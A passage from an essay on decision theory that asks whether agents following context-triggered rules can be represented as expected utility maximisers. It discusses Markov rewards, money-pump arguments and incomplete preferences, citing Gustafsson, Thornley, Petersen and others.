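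McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston later derived a similar effect from the time that options take up. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House A would take six months and earn £30,000, while house B would take a year and earn £50,000. If these are the only houses, the developer should buy B. But if house C, which also takes six months and earns £30,000, will be for sale when A is finished, the developer should buy A, because A followed by C earns £60,000 in the same year.

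The university concludes that transitivity can't easily be applied to such choices. Arkes and colleagues likewise argue that well-adapted rules can imply incoherence. Both are right if the observer records only "A" or "B", which may be all an observer can see. But the animal and the developer each serve a single goal consistently, so these examples show that an observer can easily mistake a maximiser for an incoherent agent by leaving something out of the description, not that good rules conflict with expected utility.

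### Rewards for states and actions

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards, offers a precise way to test what happens when utility is restricted. Researchers usually assume a Markov reward function, in which each reward depends on the current state and action but not on earlier history. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, often with later ones counting for less.

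Restricting utility to current states and actions does not answer the triviality objection for purely reactive rules. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some reward function if and only if each state has a list of one or more acceptable actions and the set consists of every policy that always picks from these lists. Rules that give one fixed response in each state meet this condition, because each list has a single entry. The warehouse robot's rules depend only on who is near, how full the battery is and whether a parcel is waiting. These are all part of the current state, so a reward of 1 for obeying the rules is a legitimate Markov reward.

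The restriction starts to matter when the right response depends on something the agent did earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the task "always move the same direction". Imagine that a robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Both turns at the first junction lead to the second, and the robot's state records only which junction it is at. The designer is happy with left–left or right–right but doesn't want a mixture. Write r₁(L) for the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on. If both acceptable routes are to beat both mixed ones, then

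[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] > [r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

But the two sides contain the same four rewards, so they are equal, and no such reward function exists. A designer can reward "always left" alone, but can't reward "keep turning the way you first turned" without making a change of direction equally good.

Rules that randomise cause a related problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markovian reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If mixing the three is optimal, each move must be optimal too, so playing rock every time is also an optimal policy.

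These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. So a utility function that describes an agent's rules in one environment may fail in another, even if the agent keeps the same rules.

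### The extra axiom

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward function can represent an agent's preferences. They start with preferences over probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the usual four axioms, a utility function u over histories exists. The reward for a step t after a history h can then be the utility that the step adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history.

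To remove the need for memory, they add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step t in front of two possible continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some number γ(t) from 0 to 1. What happened first can weaken a preference about what follows, or even erase it, but can't reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function of the form

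u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is a reward that depends on the step alone. The robot at the junctions violates the fifth axiom, since it prefers to turn left at the second junction if it turned left at the first, and right if it turned right.

The violation disappears if the robot's state also records its first turn. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that makes this kind of repair. It works the same way as dating the fruit, but adds only one fact, which the rule explicitly uses. The more an observer adds to the state, the more sets of rules a reward function can express, and the less it means to say that an agent maximises reward.

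Some rules resist even a complete record of the past. Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a warehouse's rule is to move as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than two near misses per shift, and it has three plans:

| Plan | Parcels per shift | Near misses per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 3 |
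| Careful | 60 | 2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The rule favours Careful over Fast, because Fast breaks the limit. Suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen plan and Idle. Fast then averages 50 parcels and 1.5 near misses, while Careful averages 30 parcels and one near miss. Both are within the limit, so the rule now favours Fast. This reversal violates independence. Recording more of the history doesn't help, because the limit applies to an average over shifts that might have happened, and no single history contains that average.

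An observer could still assign utility 1 to whatever the warehouse does. That would describe its behaviour but not how it ranks the plans.

### Utilities that change with the situation

Another way to describe an agent that acts from rules is to let its utilities depend on the situation. Instead of a utility function U(x) over outcomes x, the agent has a function U(x, c), where c is the situation it is in. Some people expect AI systems to have context-dependent utilities like these and infer that they would be less dangerous, so it matters whether U(x, c) can represent anything that U(x) cannot.

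An agent can often follow context-triggered rules without changing what it values. A warehouse robot may charge when its battery is at 15% and carry parcels when it is at 80%, and both actions may maximise the same utility function U(x), where x is the number of parcels delivered by the end of the day. The battery level affects which action is best without affecting the value of any outcome. Similarly, a foraging animal's best choice today can depend on the patches it will find the next day, even though survival remains its only goal.

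Now consider a cleaning robot with two settings for each shift, fast and quiet. By day it chooses fast, and at night it chooses quiet. Its context-dependent utilities could be:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 |
| Quiet | 1 | 2 |

An observer can always turn this into a single utility function by treating "fast by day" and "fast at night" as different outcomes. Unlike the trader's dates, these contexts recur, so the table would be proved wrong if the robot chose fast tomorrow night. A context-dependent utility function therefore has empirical content when the observer names the contexts in advance and there are far fewer contexts than choices to explain.

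Merging the contexts into one function also adds a claim about the robot that its choices so far don't support. Multiplying a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function by a positive number or adding a constant changes none of the choices it represents. If the robot has only ever chosen between settings for its current shift, multiplying just the night column by 100 would fit its behaviour equally well. But the two versions imply different choices about trades between day and night. Suppose the robot could turn three quiet days into fast ones by accepting one fast night in place of a quiet one. With the original numbers, it gains 3 and loses 1, so it should accept. With the night column multiplied by 100, it gains 3 and loses 100, so it should refuse.

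An observer could test whether one function describes the robot by asking it at noon to choose the setting for the coming night. If the robot has a single utility function over dated outcomes and learns nothing new in between, it values "fast tonight" the same at noon as at midnight, so it will choose quiet both times. If its current situation determines how it values everything, it will choose fast at noon and want to switch to quiet at midnight, and it may pay for both changes. U(x, c) is then more than a relabelling, because the robot values the same dated outcome differently depending on when it is asked. The robot might also have no rule for choosing a night setting at noon, in which case its behaviour provides no exchange rate between day and night for a single utility function to represent.

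## Can an agent that follows rules be led into a sure loss?

Suppose a factory's purchasing software must choose between three machines. Its only rule is to take the cheaper of two machines if their total costs differ by more than 10, and otherwise to take the better one. A machine's total cost is its running cost plus any fee for getting it.

| Machine | Running cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 9 |
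| B | 29 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 5 |

A and B differ in price by 9, so the software takes the better one, which is A. B and C also differ by 9, so it takes B. But A and C differ by 18, so it takes the cheaper one, which is C. Its choices form a cycle, like the job candidate's, because it ignores a price gap of 9 but not a gap of 18.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this pattern of choice in 1969. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. But a programmer could easily write a rule that makes software choose this way.

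Other ordinary rules have the same flaw. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes people who save time by walking across a lawn. No single crossing does visible damage, so one more always looks worthwhile, but the ruined lawn that results is worse than an untouched one. Arbitration by majority vote can also produce a cycle. With 100 options and 100 criteria, each option can beat the one before it on 99 criteria, while the first still beats the last on 99.

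### Charging for each swap

The factory owns machine C, and a trader offers the software three swaps at a fee of 1 each.

1. B for C. B would cost 30 in total, against 20 for C. The difference is exactly 10, so the software takes the better machine, B.
2. A for B. A would cost 39, against 29 for B, so the software takes A.
3. C for A. C would cost 21, against 38 for A, so the software takes C.

The factory has C again but has lost 3, which it could have avoided by keeping C. The trader could charge up to 7 for the last swap, because C would then cost 27, still 11 less than A. The factory would then lose 9 per lap, and the rule does not prevent another lap.

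### A rule against buying things back

The obvious fix is to add a second rule that overrides the first and forbids the software from paying to get back anything it gave up. The software then pays 1 for B and 1 for A but refuses to pay for C, so it stops at A, having paid 2 in total.

This caps the fees. It also removes the sure loss in the strict sense, because A is a better machine than C and so the factory's starting position does not dominate its final one. But by its first rule, the software still prefers C to A, even before counting the fees. It has paid 2 to end up with a machine that it would have refused in a direct swap. The same happens from the other starting points, since the software ends at B if it starts from A, and at C if it starts from B.

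The patch also depends on what counts as "what you gave up". If the trader offers another machine of the same model as C, the software may treat it as new and complete the cycle of trades. If the rule covers every machine of that model, the software will refuse to buy one even after its running cost has fallen to 5.

A better repair is to replace the faulty rule with one that puts a fixed price on each point of quality. If a point is worth 5, then A is worth 45 − 38 = 7, B is worth 6 and C is worth 5, so the software prefers A to B and B to C. If a point is worth 4, the order reverses. Either way, the preferences don't form a circle, and the software still follows a simple rule.

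### What the trader relies on

The three swaps work only under certain conditions:

- The trader knows the rules. Bales adds that an exploiter must also want to take advantage of the agent and have the means to. Someone who hopes to exploit an AI's preferences about a rare mineral needs access to the mineral.
- The same rule fires each time. If a third offer from the same trader triggered a different rule, such as "ask a manager", the swaps would stop.
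- The agent doesn't use its memory. The software compares two machines as if it had never seen either before.
- The description of each outcome leaves out its history. If "C after three pointless fees" is a different outcome from "C", the software's preferences may not run in a circle at all.

These conditions are hard to meet together outside a thought experiment. Arkes and colleagues looked through 107 articles and found none that showed a person being continually exploited in this way.

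The last condition is the most disputed, since a fine enough description can excuse any behaviour. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes to limit this by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent must be indifferent between "A, minus a fee" and "A, minus a fee, when I could have kept A for free". If he is right, the software can't escape the argument by describing the outcome more finely.

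### Agents that see the offers coming

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can use backward induction, reasoning back from the last offer. If the software held A, it would swap it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with C at a total cost of 23, while refusing would leave it with B at 30. The difference is only 7, so it prefers B and will refuse. So the first offer is a choice between B at 30 and C at 20. The software takes B and stops, having paid 1 for a machine it prefers to the one it had.

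Rabinowicz once thought that foresight protected such agents, but in 1997 he found a way to exploit them despite it. The trader still makes three offers, but now repeats any offer that the software refuses. The software will always accept the last offer, because no more will follow and each swap is to a machine it prefers. The same reasoning leads it to accept the second. It will therefore make three swaps if it accepts the first offer and two if it refuses. Three swaps would leave it with C at 23, and two would leave it with A at 40. It prefers C at 23, so it makes all three swaps and loses 3.

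This version has a weakness. The software must go on trusting its own future choices even after it has made a move that its reasoning forbids. Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Applied to the machines, it starts with the factory owning C, and the offers end as soon as the software accepts one:

1. Pay 1 to keep C.
2. Swap C for A, free of charge.
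3. Swap C for B, free of charge.

At the third offer, the software would take B. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting B, and the software prefers A to B, so it would take A. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting A. The software prefers C at 21 to A at 38, so it pays 1, and would even pay 7, to keep a machine that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would expect itself to do after a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer series that costs the agent over $1,000,000. It requires preferences that stay the same when every option improves by the same small sum. The purchasing rule meets this condition because it depends only on differences in cost.

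The argument assumes that:

- the agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally;
- it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free;
- an agent that prefers one option to another would pay at least some small amount for it;
- what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up;
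- the series of offers could occur;
- if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the bad one is.

An agent that acts from rules may not satisfy the first assumption. If the software considers only the offer in front of it, it refuses to pay 1 for a machine it already owns, refuses A, and accepts B. It pays nothing and ends up with a machine it prefers. Software without foresight therefore loses to the simple series of swaps but comes out ahead in the sophisticated series, and the reverse is true of software with foresight. To exploit the agent, a trader has to know both its rules and how far ahead it looks.

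The rule against buying things back conflicts with the fourth assumption, since it makes the choice depend on the past. Gustafsson argues that an agent that avoids losses by sticking to a plan acts irrationally if it still prefers to abandon the plan. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, then its original preferences were the problem, as the money pump was meant to show. This argument is less convincing for an agent made of rules, because it depends on the agent having an overall preference when it chooses. The software may have only two rules and an order of priority between them.

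Rabinowicz accepts that agents with circular preferences are exploitable, but denies that this proves them irrational. He says that the ability to stick to a plan is useful, but that an agent can lack it and still choose rationally at each moment.

The last assumption, that the agent will meet such a trader, matters most for predicting AI behaviour. A developer deciding what to fix has to consider how likely that is, even though a philosopher can ignore it. Bales points out that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens.

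### From circles to transitivity

An agent can violate transitivity even if its strict preferences don't form a cycle. For example, it may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. This agent won't pay to swap A for C, so the argument that it can be led into a sure loss needs another step.

One approach in *Money-Pump Arguments* is to add a small fee to A. If the agent was indifferent between A and C, it should now prefer C to A with the fee. If the fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A with the fee to B, its preferences form a cycle. But a small fee may not break the indifference. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston might remain indifferent when the trip to Boston costs $1.

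Gustafsson's other approach uses gambles. Suppose the roll of a die decides which machine the factory gets:

| Roll | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 or 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 or 6 | C | A | B |

The agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between C and A. Row by row, gamble 1 is therefore never worse than gamble 2 and is sometimes better, so the agent should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a cycle, which a trader can exploit.

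All three gambles give the same one-in-three chance of each machine. An agent with a rule for comparing overall odds would be indifferent between them and wouldn't pay to swap. Gustafsson would reply that the agent is ignoring an option that is at least as good on every roll and better on some. His argument for transitivity also assumes completeness, but a set of rules may leave some pairs of options unranked.

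### A loss that needs no exploiter

The purchasing software has a faulty rule, but an agent can also lose money when each of its rules is consistent on its own. Rabinowicz describes a couple who own things in common. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. They start with x. The wife pays a trader to exchange x for y, the husband pays to exchange y for z, and the wife pays to exchange z for x. Neither has circular preferences, but together they have paid three times and still have only x.

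Rules that share a budget can lead an agent into a sure loss even without a trader. Suppose a hospital's software can spend up to 100,000 per year of life gained under its rule for treating current patients, but only up to 10,000 under its rule for prevention, with both drawing on the same budget. It spends its last 100,000 on a treatment that gives a patient one more year, leaving nothing for a screening programme that costs 10,000 per year of life gained. Moving the 100,000 to screening would gain ten years and lose one. The prevention rule would never allow funding for a programme costing 11,000 per year of life gained, although moving 100,000 to it from treatment would gain about nine years and lose one.

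This is a variant of the hospital case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky claims there that either an observer can find a single price per life that fits all the administrator's choices, or someone could reallocate the same money and save more lives. He extends this to agents that care about several things, using the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. An agent with one rule for buying oranges and another for selling them could easily do the same.

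For agents that act from rules, this is a more serious problem than the money pump. Nobody has to know the rules or set a trap, because the loss comes from ordinary business. But there are several conditions under which the argument fails:

- The money can't move. If the law reserves part of the budget for current patients, the software has no better allocation to miss.
- The years are not equally valuable to the agent. A hospital that values a year for a current patient ten times as highly as a year gained through prevention is spending consistently. Even then, its other rules must respect the same ratio. Yudkowsky's administrator may give up eight old people to save two children, but not if he also gives up one child to save two old people.
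- The options come in large lumps. With $4 million left, the administrator can't buy an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, and may have to settle for one that saves eight lives for $4 million.
- No option falls between the two limits. If every prevention programme costs either less than 10,000 or more than 100,000 per year, and there is enough money for all the cheap ones, the two rules behave exactly like one rule with a limit of 100,000.

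Even if the software has no aim of its own, the hospital has reason to stop the waste, and can easily do so by giving both rules the same limit. This removes the inconsistency without making the software calculate the expected utility of every possible budget.

Bales accepts that an agent can lose out even when no one is exploiting it, but argues that this justifies making it immune only to losses likely to arise naturally. A developer who gives the two hospital rules a common limit does not have a similar reason to remove every inconsistency that a clever trader might find.

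### Choices that depend on the menu

An agent's choice between two options can also change when a third appears. The economist Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can judge whether such choices are consistent only by looking at something outside them, such as the agent's aims, values or norms. In his example, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest is following the rule "don't take the last one", so he has a reason to treat the last apple differently, even though the second apple seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing.

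Gustafsson discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Broome. A traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Gustafsson responds by describing the outcomes in terms of what the traveller may reasonably care about. "At home, without being a coward" is then a different outcome from "at home, as a coward", and the preferences no longer form a circle.

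That answer doesn't work for the purchasing software, which needs a longer rule to choose among three machines at once. Suppose it discards any machine that costs over 10 more than the cheapest, then takes the best remaining one. When all three machines are available, it discards A and takes B. When only A and B are available, it takes A. So whether C is available affects the choice, even though the software doesn't buy C.

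A trader can exploit this if the factory owns A. The trader first offers B and C for a fee of 1 each. The total costs are 38 for A, 30 for B and 21 for C, so the software discards A and pays for B. The trader then withdraws C and offers A back for a fee of 1. A now costs 39 and B costs 29, so the software pays for A. The factory has lost 2 in fees and has the same machine as before.

The guest's choices and the software's choices both depend on the menu, but only the software's rule responds to a difference its owner doesn't care about. An observer who recorded only their choices couldn't tell which of them had a problem.

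### Safe options and very small risks

A cautious agent might follow the rule "if one option is certain, take it; otherwise, take the option with the highest average payoff." It would choose a certain 100 over an 80% chance of 200. It would also choose a 40% chance of 200, worth 80 on average, over a 50% chance of 100, worth 50. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that a coin flip comes beforehand and the agent gets nothing if it loses the flip. Adding the flip reverses the agent's choice, so the rule violates independence, as in the Allais paradox.

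In Gustafsson's money pump for independence, an agent following this rule has a ticket that gives it an 80% chance of 200 if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. A trader offers to leave the ticket alone for a fee of 1. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to swap the agent's 80% chance for a certain 100.

An agent with foresight knows that it would accept the certain 100. If it refuses to pay, it therefore has only a 50% chance of 100, worth 50 on average. Paying leaves it with 79 on average, so it pays. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers, so it is 1 worse off however the coin and the gamble turn out.

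Without foresight, the agent refuses to pay the fee and takes the certain 100 if the coin lands heads. This isn't a sure loss, because the agent sometimes gets 100 when the ticket would have paid nothing. But its expected winnings before the coin flip fall from 80 to 50. In a repeated game, that would cost it far more than the fee.

Continuity is different because the supposed money pump against agents that violate it doesn't guarantee a loss. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it won't accept any risk of a disaster, however small, in exchange for an ordinary benefit. Bales points out that such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The payment may look foolish when the risk is tiny, but it always reduces the chance of something the agent hates.

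Even a cleverer trader might not be able to force a sure loss. Gustafsson notes that an agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and still never be led into a sure loss. This agent always picks the option with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only to break ties.

Bales also doubts that continuity violations make an agent easy to cheat in practice. Suppose a stranger asks for £100 and promises something of infinite value in return. An agent that cares about infinite value still has to consider whether the stranger is lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

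Many rule repertoires use a strict order of priority. A warehouse robot that put any reduction in the risk of injury ahead of any number of parcels would violate continuity, but nobody could use that to lead it into a sure loss. It might, however, never deliver a parcel, because every trip carries some risk.

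## What if the rules leave some options unranked?

An agent whose rules leave two options unranked violates completeness, so the representation theorem doesn't apply to it. Philosophers disagree about whether this exposes the agent to losses. The answer matters for other axioms too, because *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes complete preferences in its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, though not in its argument against circular preferences.

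### How a preferential gap arises

Suppose an office's travel software has one rule to buy the cheaper of two tickets for the same train and another to buy the cheaper of two tickets for the same flight. Neither rule covers a choice between the train and the flight, so if the software has to book one, it picks at random. The train and the flight form a preferential gap, a pair of options that the agent neither ranks nor treats as equal.

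Adding rules doesn't always close the gap. The software could also have one rule for taking the faster journey and another for taking the one with lower emissions. The flight is faster and the train is cleaner, so the rules conflict. If arbitration picks one of the two rules at random, the software still has no ranking. If the speed rule always has priority, the software always picks the flight and the gap disappears. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) describes a similar source of incomplete preferences in people, who may find several utility functions reasonable and reach no overall judgement when these conflict.

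An agent can satisfy completeness without storing a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having stored the answer. On this view, an agent that acts from rules violates completeness only if it applies them to a pair and still gets no answer.

### Telling a gap from indifference

A coin flip could also mean that the agent finds the two options equally good. Formally, an agent is indifferent between A and B if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, and has a preferential gap if neither holds. An observer can tell which is the case by slightly improving one option. Suppose the train and the flight both cost £60, and the train fare drops to £55. An indifferent agent would now take the train, because even a small improvement breaks a tie. The travel software would still flip a coin, because it has no rule for comparing trains with flights.

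No utility function over tickets fits this behaviour. If a coin flip meant equal utility, the £60 flight would have the same utility as both the £60 train and the £55 train. The two train tickets would then have equal utility, but the software always buys the cheaper one.

People also seem to leave some options unranked. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, argues that completeness is neither a compelling standard nor a plausible account of human psychology, and that incomplete preferences help explain various well-known behavioural anomalies. However, ordinary choice data can hide incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems with human values generally hides them, because people must prefer one of two alternatives and can't call them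 incomparable.

### The money pump for completeness

Let A be the train at £60, A⁻ the same train at £65, and B the flight at £60. The software prefers A to A⁻ but ranks neither against B. It holds A, and it knows that a trader will make up to two offers:

1. At node 1, the software can keep A or swap it for B. If it keeps A, the offers end.
2. At node 2, it can keep B or swap it for A⁻.

If the software swaps both times, it ends up paying £65 for a train it already had for £60. But it could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer B to A at node 1 or A⁻ to B at node 2. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, prefers what it is getting at every swap.

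Gustafsson calls a money pump like this "non-forcing". He adds that it is a poor way to make money, since the trader may only end up exchanging a flight for a train. Although nothing forces the loss, software that flips a coin at each node will end up with A⁻ one time in four.

### A rule that looks back

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Neither Savage's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that a bookmaker can exploit inconsistent degrees of belief, don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

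Some critics replied that this definition is too narrow, and that any theorem deriving useful properties from sensible principles of choice should count as a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter, because the argument about AI depends on the claim about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments could support that claim, but they rest on assumptions that an agent might not satisfy.

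Thornley says the argument for completeness rests on the doubtful assumption that the agent won't adopt a simple policy of never choosing an option after turning down one it prefers. When the travel software reaches node 2, it has already turned down A. It prefers A to A⁻, so the policy rules out A⁻ and the software keeps the flight. Its chance of a loss falls from one in four to zero.

This policy is itself a context-triggered rule. When an available option is worse than something the agent gave up, the agent discards that option. Unlike the software's other rules, this one depends on the agent's history as well as the current options.

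The purchasing software with circular preferences could also protect itself by looking back, but its rule against buying back old machines made it refuse a swap it preferred. Thornley's policy never does this, provided that:

- the agent's strict preferences are transitive;
- it knows in advance which trades it will be offered;
- it can use backward induction.

In his proof, an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy can make it act against a preference only by ruling out the option it prefers. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, which rules out B, and prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Both remaining options are then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A and the conflict would never have arisen. The same reasoning covers longer series with more outcomes.

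An agent that can't foresee its options may give up A and then find that everything left is worse than A. Thornley attributes such a loss to a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, not to a defect in the agent's preferences. This is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but many real agents that act from rules lack foresight, so the policy only partly protects them.

### A pump that does force a loss

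Gustafsson accepts that the two-offer pump fails, and builds a longer one. The software again holds the train at £60. Accepting any of the following offers ends the series:

1. Take the train at £65.
2. Take the train at £70.
3. Take the flight at £60.
4. Take the flight at £65.

If it refuses all four, it keeps the train at £60. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent is cautious: it won't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything it prefers. Working back from the end:

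- At offer 4, the software has no preference between the flight at £65 and the train at £60, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, waiting might therefore leave it with the flight at £65, which is worse than the flight at £60, and can't lead to anything it prefers to that flight. It would accept.
- At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between the train at £70 and the flight at £60. It has no preference, so it might choose either.
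- At offer 1, waiting might therefore leave it with the train at £70, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the train at £65. It accepts, and pays £5 more for a train it already had.

Thornley's policy stops this pump too. If the software reaches offer 4, it has already turned down the flight at £60, so it can't take it at £65 and must keep the train. Likewise, once it has turned down the train at £65, it can't take it at £70. Waiting at offer 1 therefore leads to either the train or the flight at £60. Neither is worse than the train at £65, and one is better, so the software waits.

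Gustafsson agrees that a requirement to follow such a policy would block his argument, but he denies that rationality can require it. He assumes that only the options an agent can still reach should matter, so at node 2 of the shorter pump, the agent should ignore A because it can no longer get it. In online replies to Thornley, Gustafsson added that this holds even if the agent remembers turning A down. He also argued that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent could avoid them equally well by completing its preferences.

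The sunk-cost objection matters less for predicting what software will do, because a rule can fire whether or not the agent has a reason to follow it. The other objection matters more, because a programmer could replace the coin flip with "when no other rule applies, take the train", which would prevent the loss and require no memory. By the software's preferences, this rule is neither better nor worse than Thornley's policy, so we can't tell from the threat of money pumps which of the two to expect.

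Bales's objection to the exploitability premise concerns continuity, and he is more favourable to the completeness pump than Thornley is. But in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and that decision theory should be revised to give useful advice to agents who have them.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

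Thornley's proof covers agents with transitive preferences that know which trades are coming. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, called Strong Maximality, which works in two steps:

1. Eliminate every option that you strictly disprefer to another.
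2. Eliminate any remaining option that you find exactly as good as an eliminated one.

For example, suppose the travel software prefers a cheap train ticket to an expensive one and is indifferent between the expensive ticket and a coach, but has no rule comparing the cheap ticket with the coach. It eliminates the expensive ticket and then the coach.

These preferences aren't transitive, since transitivity would require the software to prefer the cheap ticket to the coach. They do satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which rules out strict preferences within any cycle of options where each is at least as good as the next. Bradley argues that rationality requires no more than this. The condition suits rule repertoires, which may compare neighbouring options in a chain without comparing the two at its ends.

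Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the idea to whole plans. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable when it chooses and that no other plan strictly dominated earlier. At node 2 of the two-offer pump, keeping B and swapping for A⁻ are both acceptable on their own, but the plan of keeping A dominated the plan that ends in A⁻, so the agent keeps B.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. The main results, for agents that satisfy Suzumura consistency, are:

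| Uncertainty | How the agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strong Maximality, one choice at a time | The agent is unexploitable |
| None | Dynamic Strong Maximality, looking ahead afresh at each node | The agent can reach all the outcomes that Strong Maximality allowed at the start, and no others |
| The chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | As above | A plan acceptable now stays acceptable, and the agent's earlier self would accept any plan it accepts later |
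| None | Dynamic Strong Maximality with backward induction | The agent reaches an outcome that Strong Maximality allowed at the start |
| Chances may depend on the agent's later plans | As above | The agent's plans stay consistent over time, as in the third row |

When the agent has no preference between several options at a later node, backward induction here means solving the problem once for each option and choosing the best solution. Petersen also proves that Strong Maximality with this kind of backward induction doesn't guarantee opportunism, so the agent also needs the backward-looking part of the rule.

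### Would the rules make a deal?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent that leaves some options unranked can still do better by ranking them. They model the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. In their example, John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
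|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Both could gain by signing a contract to give up these vetoes. Their joint preferences would then be complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

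If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract has to be random. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 60 other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first swap, and David agrees to a 50% chance of giving up his veto on the second. On average, they gain 30 anchovy pizzas and give up 30, so they end up replacing 30 mushroom pizzas with 30 pepperoni ones, which gives each of them 30 more units of utility.

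The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. This is the case whenever two options remain unranked after one is slightly improved, as with the train and the flight. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such agents have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that an agent with nothing left to gain from such commitments is a utility maximiser.

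Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several limits. The subagents may disagree about which offers to expect, in which case there may be no probabilities that suit both. Their interests may also change as trading time runs out. And, oddly, they plan ahead when signing the contract but ignore the future when trading. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this could describe an agent whose preferences were shaped in advance by a designer, evolution or a training process.

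Without that reply, the argument doesn't cover rule repertoires. John and David each have something to gain from the deal, but a rule such as "buy the cheaper train ticket" has no interests to bargain over. Unless the agent can also evaluate and change its own rules, the contract has to come from outside the agent.

### Thornley's reply

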